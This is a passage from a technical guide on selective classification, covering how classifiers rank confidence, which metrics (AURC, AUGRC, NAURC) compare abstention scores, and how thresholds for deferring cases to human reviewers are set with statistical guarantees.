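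Lists have practical drawbacks too. They take reviewers' time away from uncertain cases, where it may prevent more errors. In the 1,000-case example, suppose 70 of the 700 confident cases are sensitive and the model has the same 2% error rate on them as on the rest. The model would get one or two of them wrong, while reviewers with a 10% error rate would get seven wrong. If the reviewers have no spare time, 70 uncertain cases would have to go back to the model. Waiting for a reviewer can also do harm, for instance when a child needs protection quickly. A broad category such as "anything about a child" will include many routine decisions, so a short list of specific actions is easier to justify than a long list of topics.

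The model may be more accurate than the available people even on the cases it is least sure of, in which case accuracy gives no reason to defer. In the 1,000-case example, an average human error rate above 22% on the deferred cases isn't enough to establish this. If the model errs on 60 of the 200 least certain cases, as in the split above, reviewers with a 25% error rate would still make ten fewer errors. The organisation should first check whether people do better on some group of the deferred cases, as the doctors did on 5% of the images. It can also try to improve the human decisions, by giving each case to two people or by showing them the model's answer, and then compare the error rates again. If the model is still more accurate, deferring sensitive cases has to be justified by the value of a human hearing or by a legal duty, and the organisation has to accept the additional errors.

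## Which confidence score should decide what the model keeps?

The confidence score ranks the cases, and the threshold determines how many of the top-ranked ones the system keeps. Only the order of the scores matters, so the best score is the one that most reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones. For most networks, the largest softmax probability is a sensible first choice, and a few hundred held-out cases are often enough to show whether another score does better.

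### Scores from the logits

Suppose a classifier sorts scans into three classes. It returns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for scan A, and 2, 0.8 and 0.8 for scan B. The softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for A, and 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 for B. Five common scores give these values:

| Score | Calculation | Scan A | Scan B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest pₖ | 0.665 | 0.624 | A |
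| Softmax margin | largest pₖ minus second largest | 0.421 | 0.436 | B |
| Maximum logit | largest zₖ | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Logit margin | largest zₖ minus second largest | 1 | 1.2 | B |
| Negative entropy | Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ | −0.832 | −0.923 | A |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability, so it is negated to make a higher score mean more confidence.

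If a person could review only one of these scans, the choice of score would decide which one. Scan A would be sent if the system used either margin, because its runner-up is closer to its top class. Scan B would be sent if the system used maximum softmax probability, because its top class has a lower probability.

With only two classes, most of this disagreement disappears. The maximum softmax probability, both margins and the negative entropy depend only on the size of the difference between the two logits and increase with it, so they rank cases identically. A hospital that sorts scans into normal and suspicious therefore gains nothing by switching among these four scores.

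If the softmax probabilities were the true probabilities of each class, no score could give a lower error rate than the maximum softmax probability at any coverage. This is Chow's rule again. Real networks only approximate those probabilities, so another score may give a lower error rate in practice.

### Measuring how well a score ranks

The risk-coverage curve gives the full picture, but researchers who compare dozens of scores want a single number. The usual one is the area under the curve, or AURC, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. Lower is better. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula:

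AURC = −E[ln(1 − G(s)) · ℓ]

Here G(s) is the share of predictions with a lower score, so 1 − G(s) is a prediction's rank from the top as a fraction of all predictions. The loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Among 1,000 cases, an error ranked 10th has a weight of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, while an error ranked 600th has a weight of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A hospital that runs at 70% coverage accepts both wrong predictions, but the first counts about nine times as much in AURC.

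This weighting can reverse a comparison between two systems. In an example from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), one system scores better on AURC despite being less accurate and ranking its answers less well, because the other system made an error at very high confidence. The paper proposes a replacement, AUGRC, which takes the share of all cases that the classifier both keeps and gets wrong, and averages it across coverage levels. At 70% coverage in the 1,000-case example, this share is 14/1,000, while the selective risk is 14/700. AUGRC gives the error in 10th place a weight of 0.99 and the error in 600th place a weight of 0.40.

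A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores how many errors the classifier makes, so it can mislead someone choosing between classifiers. For example, a model that is 60% accurate can have a higher AUROC (0.90) than one that is 95% accurate (0.85).

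AUGRC combines AUROC with the accuracy a:

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)²/2

The 60% model has an AUGRC of 0.104 and the 95% model 0.008, so the more accurate model does much better on this metric, where lower is better. AUGRC may mostly reflect accuracy when it is used to compare different classifiers. For the 60% model, 0.08 of the 0.104 would remain even with a perfect ranking. When the base classifier is fixed, as it is for a post-hoc wrapper, accuracy is constant, and the confidence score with the better AUROC always has the better AUGRC too.

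AURC has a similar problem across classifiers. Cattelan and Silva note that an AURC of 0.05 could come from a perfect ranking of one classifier's answers or a random ranking of another's. They therefore rescale it:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (R − AURC*)

NAURC rescales AURC so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random ranking gets 1. It uses AURC*, the AURC of a perfect ranking, and R, the classifier's error rate at full coverage, which is also the AURC of a random ranking. One reason to prefer NAURC to AUROC is that a confidence score tuned for the highest AUROC may not have the lowest AURC.

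All these averages include coverages that the organisation will never use. If two curves cross, the score with the better average may be worse at the coverage the organisation does use. Comparing systems at different coverages can also be misleading. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two question-answering models. One answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%), but the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates only at equal coverage.

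A hospital with enough radiologists to read 30% of its scans should compare scores at 70% coverage. It needs many held-out cases, because if one score leaves 14 errors among 700 cases and another leaves 18, chance could easily explain the difference. The hospital may also want to weight the errors, since the standard versions of these measures count a missed tumour and a false alarm equally. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends measures that accept other losses, particularly when some classes are rare.

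### Repairing a poor score

Cattelan and Silva compared more than 20 post-hoc scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 held-out images for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not get below a 5% error rate when they used its maximum softmax probability as the score. Changing the score brought the error rate down to 2% at 55.3% coverage and lowered the NAURC from 0.44 to 0.17, without changing any of the network's answers.

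The new score is the largest logit after two adjustments:

g(x) = maxₖ (zₖ − μ) / ‖z − μ‖ₚ, where ‖v‖ₚ = (Σₖ |vₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The builder subtracts the mean logit μ from every logit, then divides the results by their p-norm, a measure of their size. A larger p gives more weight to the largest values. The score is close to 1 when the top class's logit is much larger than the others, and lower when other logits are close to it.

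An example with 1,000 classes shows why this can help. For image A, the top logit is 8, the runner-up is 4 and the other 998 are 0. For image B, the top logit is 8, the runner-up is 6.8 and the others are −2. The maximum softmax probability is about 0.74 for both. In image A, the 998 lowest classes take about 25% of the probability because there are so many of them. In image B, most of the remaining probability goes to the runner-up. With p = 5, the new score is 0.99 for image A and 0.92 for image B. The 998 small logits are almost zero after centring, and raising them to the fifth power removes nearly all of their remaining influence.

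The adjustment most improved networks that were underconfident, although Cattelan and Silva had expected it to work by correcting overconfidence. Networks with very high softmax probabilities tended to rank their answers well already. The cause is still uncertain, but they suspect training techniques such as label smoothing, which teaches the network to give some probability to every class, and mixup, which trains it on blends of images and labels.

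The adjustment improved the ranking for 58 of the 84 classifiers, but for the other 26 the maximum softmax probability was already as good as anything Cattelan and Silva tried. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the adjustment made the ranking worse, raising NAURC from 0.184 to 0.202. They therefore recommend checking the adjusted score on held-out data and keeping the softmax probability if the ranking doesn't improve.

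Tuning is easy because p is the only setting, and trying the whole numbers from 0 to 10 is enough. Fewer than 500 labelled images gave nearly the best possible result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and fewer than 100 were enough on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The builder doesn't need the logits if the model returns all its softmax probabilities, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which subtracting the mean removes.

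The gains also held under moderate distribution shift. Cattelan and Silva tuned p on ordinary ImageNet images, then tested the classifiers on a newly collected set and on images damaged by blur, noise and other effects. A ResNet-50 network was 80.8% accurate on the original images and 69.8% on the new set. To get back to 80.8% on the new set, it could keep 78.7% of the images when they were ranked by the adjusted score and 76.2% when they were ranked by the softmax probability. At the second of five levels of damage, it could keep 58.6% and 52.3%. The adjusted score ranked less well on the harder images, but only by about as much as expected from the drop in accuracy.

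After tuning, the classifiers' ranking on AURC depended almost entirely on their accuracy. A builder choosing among pretrained models should therefore fix their confidence scores before comparing the models, and will then usually want the most accurate one.

This repair is useless for a two-class model because it gives every case the same score. Subtracting the mean leaves logits of d/2 and −d/2, where d is the difference between the original two, and dividing by the norm then cancels the size of d. A better ranking for the hospital's normal-or-suspicious classifier has to use information other than d.

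### What separates a score from a perfect ranking

At 70% coverage in the 1,000-case example, the system's accuracy is 98%, while a perfect ranking would give 100%. Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall of two percentage points the selective classification gap. They show that, at any coverage, the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Label noise is uncertainty that the input cannot resolve, such as a shadow on a scan about which experts disagree.
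- Model limits are errors that a better classifier could have avoided with the same input.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong cases. It compares the cases that the score selects with an equal number that the model is most likely to get right.
- Sampling noise comes from measuring performance on a limited number of cases. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many.
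- Practical slack covers imperfect training, distribution shift, tied scores and error in setting the threshold.

Rabanser and Papernot illustrated some of these terms with Gemma 3, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions. The average gap over all coverages was 0.107 for a version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion, which fits the idea that a more capable model has a smaller gap. For the smaller model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

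The terms interact, so a builder can't cleanly divide the two percentage points among them. A larger model may reduce both model limits and ranking error. The list still helps in deciding what to work on. A post-hoc wrapper doesn't change label noise or model limits, so a new score can reduce only the ranking error and some of the practical slack. If experts disagree about the labels for most of the model's confident errors, a better score won't help much.

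### Why better calibration may not improve the ranking

Suppose held-out data show that answers with 99% confidence are right 93% of the time, and answers with 82% confidence are right 70% of the time. A developer can recalibrate the model by replacing 0.99 with 0.93 and 0.82 with 0.70. If the replacement function is strictly increasing, the cases stay in the same order, so at 70% coverage the system keeps the same 700 cases, with the same 14 errors. Recalibration helps with the cost rules of the previous section, which need real probabilities, but it can't move a confident error below the threshold at a given coverage.

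Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, divides the scores into a few intervals and gives every case in an interval the same value. This discards the order of cases within each interval, so the system can no longer set a threshold there. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for abstention, even though it often improves calibration.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. This never changes the predicted class. In a two-class task it doesn't change how cases rank by confidence either, because every difference between logits shrinks or grows by the same factor. With three or more classes, two cases can swap places. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1 their confidence scores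 are 0.576 and 0.512, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428. The order reverses because raising the temperature moves probability towards weaker classes, and the first case has two classes fairly close to the top one while the second has only one.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare and that temperature scaling therefore has little effect on the ranking. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes, comparing four approaches:

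- the plain maximum softmax probability;
- the same score after temperature scaling;
- self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples while the network learns;
- an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks.

Temperature scaling improved calibration on all three networks but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training improved both slightly, and ensembles reduced the gap the most. These two methods can reorder cases much more than a temperature can, but they are also much harder to add to a finished model. Self-adaptive training requires retraining the model, and an ensemble requires training and running several networks. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their study because of this extra computation, and because recent work suggests that ensembles may help mainly by being more accurate.

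Temperature scaling can improve the ranking substantially when the builder chooses T for that purpose. In Cattelan and Silva's results for EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing T for calibration lowered NAURC from 0.44 to 0.35, while choosing T for the lowest AURC lowered NAURC to 0.20. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, which gives the weaker classes more influence on the softmax probability. For a network with many classes, temperature scaling is worth trying if the builder tunes T to minimize AURC.

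Good calibration and good ranking can require different settings. Across Cattelan and Silva's classifiers, the temperature chosen for calibration cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 13.1 percentage points to 3.0, but improved the ranking much less than the p-norm did. An organisation that needs both can take the score that ranks best and convert it into probabilities with a fitted increasing function, which keeps the order the same.

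### Learning a score from right and wrong answers

A network's final layer discards much of what the earlier layers compute, so two scans can have the same softmax probabilities but very different features (the numbers passed to the final layer). If the network often misclassifies scans with certain features, a second model can learn this from held-out cases and give such scans lower confidence scores.

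Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict, from 512 internal features of a ResNet-18 classifier, whether the classifier's answer was wrong. They used it to find out how much information about errors the classifier's own confidence missed. During training, the small network gained almost no advantage over that confidence on CIFAR-10, an easy task for modern networks, but a considerable one on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. When they used an ensemble, the small network again added very little.

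A builder can check whether the existing score leaves room for improvement by training a second model on held-out cases to predict the classifier's errors. If the second model predicts new errors no better than the score does, that kind of model can do little to improve the ranking. A richer model or richer inputs might still help, though learning from the raw measurements didn't help with the river-temperature classifier.

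Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c(x) says how common inputs like x are among the cases the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) how common they are among those it gets wrong. Of all the rules that withhold a given share of the right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. The ratio rises with the probability that the answer is right, so in theory it gives the same ranking as that probability. Its advantage is that a builder can estimate it without relying on the softmax output.

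One of their estimates, Δ-KNN, works by comparing distances:

1. Run the classifier on labelled cases and store their internal features in two groups, right answers and wrong answers.
2. For a new case, find the nearest stored cases in each group. Heng and Soh found that 25 to 50 neighbours worked well.
3. Average the logarithms of the distances in each group.
4. Subtract the average for the right answers from the average for the wrong answers.

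If a new scan is at distance 2 from its neighbours among the cases the model got right and distance 4 from its neighbours among the cases it got wrong, its score is ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69. If both distances are 3, its score is 0. Another version, Δ-MDS, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group instead of storing every case. Heng and Soh got their best results by adding one of these scores to the logit margin, scaled so that neither dominates.

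The scores were tested on ImageNet and six variants with drawings, unusual viewpoints and other changes. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, the average NAURC (lower is better) was 0.387 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.200 for the logit margin and 0.163 for Δ-KNN plus the logit margin. With EVA, a conventionally trained classifier tested on four of these datasets, the logit margin scored 0.172 and the best combination 0.157. On Amazon product reviews from a shifted test set, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.401 and the best combination 0.387.

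Most of the improvement on images came from replacing the softmax probability with the logit margin, which needs no labelled data. The distance score added a smaller gain and requires access to internal features and a store of labelled cases. With only 0.1% of the labelled ImageNet data, about one image per class, the Δ-KNN combination did no better than the logit margin alone. It was somewhat better with 1% of the data and clearly better with 10%. Heng and Soh didn't test the p-norm adjustment, so we can't tell from their results whether using the stored features would beat it.

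### When the model returns only text

Many organisations now classify text by sending it to a large language model with an instruction such as "Is this comment abusive? Answer yes or no." The model may run on another company's computers and return only words, which leaves the builder without logits or internal features. Some interfaces also give the probability of each token, the small piece of text the model produces at each step. The builder can then use the probability of the "yes" or "no" token as a score, much like the softmax probability.

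Two other scores need only the returned text, and *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes both. To get a vote share, the builder asks the model the same question several times with some randomness on. If 8 of 10 replies are "yes", the score for "yes" is 0.8. To get a stated confidence, the builder asks the model to rate an answer from 0 to 100, and may average several ratings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated confidence is usually too high, and that even when it matches accuracy on average, it can be unreliable for a particular input.

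When many cases get the same confidence score, the system can't rank them against each other. Overconfidence alone wouldn't spoil the ranking. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether film reviews were positive and to state its confidence. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Rejecting 23.6% of the reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because no threshold would reject a share between those two.

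They compared several scores on four text datasets, with these average results:

| Score | AUROC | Share of cases with the five most common values | Cost relative to asking for the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0% | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 92% | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 93% | 2.3× |
| Vote share from four replies | 0.573 | 100% | 4.0× |
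| Average stated confidence from four replies | 0.678 | 45% | 6.8× |
| Stated confidence weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 1% | 1.7× |

None of these scores ranks the cases well, given that random ranking would get 0.5. The vote share is the weakest because four replies to a yes-or-no question can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2.

The last row is Merdjanovska and colleagues' own method. When the model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to other digits that it could have written. The method averages over them:

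confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is certainly 5, the confidence is (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 80) + 5 = 93. On the film reviews, this method produced at least 630 distinct values, and the system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of cases. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with an interface that returns only text.

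Ties can also distort the evaluation. If a score allows only three thresholds, its risk-coverage curve has only a few real points, and joining them with straight lines includes coverages the system can't reach. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the vote share ranked first of five methods when they drew straight lines, but last when they drew steps, which reflect the available thresholds.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found the same coarseness in nine language models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. The models' stated confidence had between 1 and 13 usable levels. One model, GPT-5-nano, gave practically the same confidence for every case, so no threshold could separate its answers. Recalibration can't fix this, because it can't turn one value into several.

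Sun and colleagues report that stated confidence ranks cases well, despite the low AUROC values above, but the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues measured how well the score separates cases whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". A model that is usually right does well on this even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues' measure is more relevant to an abstain option.

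To get a finer score, Sun and colleagues queried the model ten times per case, with either rephrased or narrower questions, and fitted a small statistical model to combine the replies. The narrower questions gave most models over 100 usable score levels. The extra queries had an unpredictable effect on the study's measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, ten rephrased questions raised it from 0.80 to 0.95 on a test of logical inference but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.79 on biomedical questions. In general, the extra queries helped when the model was weak at the task and sometimes did harm when it was already strong. The combined score can also change the system's answers, so it replaces the base classifier's decision as well as its confidence.

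For open questions answered in sentences, a builder can sample several replies, group those with the same meaning and measure how widely the replies are spread across the groups. Researchers call this measure semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the model's own token probabilities on three models and three sets of factual questions, with the model answering the same share of questions under each score. Of the withheld answers, 59.5% would have been wrong with token probabilities and 84.6% with semantic entropy. Grouping by meaning adds nothing when the replies are fixed class labels, so this gain doesn't carry over to an ordinary classifier.

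Another option is to compute the score outside the language model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this for scientific claims. A language model breaks a claim into separate conditions, such as the population studied and the direction of an effect. A second, smaller model then estimates how strongly the available evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The confidence score is the largest difference between support and contradiction among the conditions that the claim depends on. This method works with any language model that returns text, but only for tasks with written evidence to check against. A drawback of using the largest difference is that the score is high when the evidence clearly supports one condition, even if it barely mentions the others.

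## How is the threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

An organisation that can put a cost on errors and reviews can derive its threshold from the cost rule. Otherwise, it usually sets a target for the error rate or for coverage. An error target is harder to meet than a coverage target because errors are rare and checking the target requires correct labels.

### Why the obvious method is optimistic

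The naive method is to run the classifier on held-out data and pick the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target. In the 1,000-case example, a builder with a 2% target would find 14 errors among the top 700 cases and set the threshold there.

This estimate has two weaknesses. First, the count of 14 errors comes from a single sample. If the true error rate at that threshold were 3%, a sample of 700 would still contain 14 or fewer errors about 7% of the time. Second, the builder has looked at hundreds of thresholds and kept the lowest one that passed, which favours thresholds where the sample happened to contain few errors. If a builder tested ten thresholds on separate samples, each with a true error rate of 3%, at least one would appear to meet the 2% target about half the time. Thresholds tested on the same data share most of their cases, so the real effect is smaller,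 but in the same direction.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested the naive rule on models that choose among options written in plain language. The rule sets the threshold where the observed accuracy first reaches the target, so they expected the true accuracy to fall short about half the time. They ran 190 evaluations, each with thousands of random draws of calibration data (the held-out cases used to set the threshold). In 147 of them, the rule did not reliably meet its accuracy target.

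### How many cases one threshold needs

Suppose the builder fixes one threshold in advance and wants to show that its error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors among n accepted cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 accepted cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If the sample contains errors, the builder needs more cases:

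| Errors among accepted cases | To show a rate below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | about 773 |

The 299 cases must all be accepted cases, so at 70% coverage the builder has to label about 427 to get them. A Bayesian calculation by Brom and Weigang, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, gives almost the same minimum, 298.

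A good system can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. It would pass a test that allows up to three errors in 773 cases about 46% of the time. The builder should plan for a larger sample and fix its size beforehand, because adding cases until the test passes is another way of picking a lucky result.

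Higher confidence requires fairly few extra cases by comparison. Rabanser and Papernot give the sampling error as proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. Because δ enters only through a logarithm, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the minimum number of cases, when none are errors, from 299 to 688.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm

In practice, builders want to use the data to find the threshold as well as to test it. The 2017 algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv, called Selection with Guaranteed Risk, allows this by charging for each threshold it tries. The user supplies a target error rate, a value of δ and m labelled held-out cases. The algorithm then works as follows:

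1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence score.
2. Put the threshold at the middle case, and count the errors e among the n cases at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate, by solving the equation below.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat for k rounds, halving the remaining range each time, where k is log₂ m rounded up.

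The equation in step 3 is

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the binomial tail, the probability of e errors or fewer if the true rate is b. The solution is the rate at which a result this good would have a probability of only δ/k. Each bound is too low with a probability of at most δ/k, so the chance that any of the k bounds is too low is at most δ.

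Take 1,000 held-out cases, a target of 3% and δ = 5%. There are ten rounds, so each bound uses a probability of 0.5%. With plausible error counts, the first four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 2.5% | Accept more |
| 2 | 750 | 18 | 2.4% | 4.2% | Accept fewer |
| 3 | 625 | 8 | 1.3% | 2.9% | Accept more |
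| 4 | 687 | 13 | 1.9% | 3.7% | Accept fewer |

The remaining rounds search between 625 and 687 accepted cases. The naive method would accept at least 750, because the observed rate at 750 is still below 3%. On a sample of this size, the guarantee therefore requires people to decide at least 63 more cases.

Halving the range keeps the correction small. For 14 errors in 700 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3.1% if the builder fixed the threshold in advance, 3.8% after dividing δ by ten, and 4.9% after dividing it by 1,000 to allow for every possible threshold. The bounds hold for any confidence score, but a score that ranks cases badly can leave the final bound far from the target.

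Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.001, setting thresholds on about 5,000 images for the CIFAR datasets and 25,000 for ImageNet. In all 38 combinations of network, task and target error rate, the error rate on separate test images stayed below the bound. Coverage depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. On CIFAR-100, the classifier decided 21.3% of the images at a 2% target and 59.5% at a 10% target. On ImageNet, with only the network's first answer counting, a ResNet-50 decided 25.9% of the images at a 2% target and 48.8% at 5%.

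Those figures mainly reflect the networks of the time. At the same 2% error rate, the newer ViT-L/16-384 network kept more than twice as many ImageNet images as ResNet-50, although Cattelan and Silva measured that rate and did not certify it.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of the correction by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the true error rate is above the target. The p-value is again a binomial tail, the probability of as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate equaled the target. A p-value of δ or less certifies the threshold.

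The builder can test every threshold at level δ divided by the number of thresholds, or test them in a fixed order, from highest to lowest, each at level δ, and stop at the first failure. The fixed order needs no division because the procedure can certify a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose the builder in the previous example starts at 500 accepted cases and every threshold before 687 cases passes. At 687 cases, 13 errors give a p-value just under 5%, so that threshold passes too. At 700 cases, 14 errors give a p-value of about 7%, and the procedure stops. It therefore accepts at least 687 cases, more than Geifman and El-Yaniv's search could certify from the same data.

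Testing thresholds in a fixed order is weakest at the start. With a 3% target, a threshold can't pass until it accepts at least 99 cases, even if none are errors, and one error among the most confident predictions can then end the procedure before it certifies any threshold. Starting at a lower threshold helps, provided the builder chooses it without looking at the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ divided among them.

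The method can control several error rates at once. A hospital could set one limit on the error rate among scans the system clears and another among scans it flags, then search over pairs of cut-offs. A pair passes only if the larger of its two p-values, one for each limit, is small enough.

Learn then Test reliably met its accuracy target in all 190 evaluations by Brom and Weigang. They also tried a Bayesian rule that examines every threshold and keeps the lowest one that qualifies. This rule decided more cases on average than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it has no comparable guarantee. An organisation that needs to defend its error rate to an auditor has a good reason to choose Learn then Test, even though it may decide fewer cases.

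### Controlling the average instead

Conformal methods also give guarantees without assuming anything about the shape of the data. They need only exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) applies the idea to a loss chosen by the user. For an abstain option, a suitable loss is 1 if the system keeps a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The builder then picks the lowest threshold t that satisfies

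(E(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here E(t) is the number of held-out cases that the system keeps and gets wrong, n is the total number of held-out cases, and α is the target. The method adds one imaginary case that the system gets wrong. With 1,000 cases and a target of 1.5%, it allows 14 errors, so it would accept the top 700 cases of the running example.

This is a weaker kind of guarantee than Learn then Test's. The theorem, as stated in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is that the expected loss on a new case is at most α, where the expectation is over both the new case and the random draw of calibration data. A hospital sets its threshold on only one draw, so its own long-run error rate may be above α. Under Learn then Test, the chance of drawing calibration data that leads to a rate above α is at most δ.

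The target limits wrong automatic answers as a share of all cases, including those that people decide. If the system answered 100 of 1,000 cases and got 14 of them wrong, it would still meet the 1.5% target, although 14% of its answers would be wrong. This may suit an organisation that wants to limit the total number of automatic errors, but it doesn't suit one whose staff need to know how far they can trust an automatic answer.

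Selective risk can't directly replace this loss, because the theorem requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold never adds cases that the system keeps and gets wrong, but it can increase selective risk if the cases removed were mostly right. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that, without this condition, the method can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that replaces the loss on each case at a given threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but is wasteful when the original loss rises often. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition matters because it makes the method stable, and proves guarantees for other stable methods.

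### Guarantees for rare classes

An overall target can hide poor results on a rare class. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a system that wrongly clears all 20 still has an error rate of only 2%. Singh and colleagues studied this problem in conformal prediction, the method by which their system lists the classes it can't rule out. (It defers a case unless exactly one is left.)

To build the sets, the system calculates one minus the model's probability for the correct class on every held-out case. It then finds the cut-off that puts 90% of these values at or below it, with a small correction for sample size. The set for a new case contains every class for which one minus the model's probability is at or below the cut-off. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the correct class "coverage", but this section calls it the "inclusion rate" to avoid confusion with the share of cases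 that the classifier decides.

When all cases share one cut-off, the common class largely determines it. The class-conditional version, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates a separate cut-off from the held-out cases of each class, so the 90% target applies within each class.

Singh and colleagues compared the two versions on their 15 datasets, which ranged from 937 to 284,807 records and in which the rare class made up between 0.17% and 30% of cases. They combined seven types of classifier with three calibration settings and repeated each combination with ten random seeds, 3,150 runs in all. These were the averages:

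| Method | Inclusion rate for the rare class | Cases deferred |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all cases | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| Separate cut-off for each class | 92.2% | 38.3% |

The single cut-off did worst when the classes were very unequal in size. Failures of truck air-pressure systems made up 1.7% of records, and with one family of models their inclusion rate rose from 0.8% with the single cut-off to 89.8% with separate cut-offs. For credit-card defaults, which made up 22.1% of records, the rate rose from 57.7% to 90.3%.

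Protecting the rare class roughly tripled the number of cases for people to decide. Singh and colleagues report that average cost still fell from 0.413 to 0.143, but these figures appear to leave out the cost of reviews. At their usual cost of 0.5 per review, deferring 38.3% of cases would alone add 0.19 to the average cost.

For a hospital, the class-conditional guarantee means the system automatically clears at most 10% of ill patients, on average over calibration draws. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of automatic answers that are wrong. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 are ill, the system could wrongly flag 98 of the 980 healthy ones and still meet the target. If it also correctly flagged 10 ill patients, about nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

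Rare classes also leave few cases for setting the cut-off. With 30 ill patients in the held-out data, the true inclusion rate has a standard deviation of about five percentage points across calibration draws, so a 90% target may easily yield 85%. Singh and colleagues recommend smoothing the scores or pooling similar classes when there are fewer than 50 cases. To show with 95% confidence that the system clears fewer than 1% of ill patients, a hospital needs 299 ill patients and no misses. At a prevalence of 2%, it would have to label about 15,000 scans to find that many.

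### Setting a coverage target

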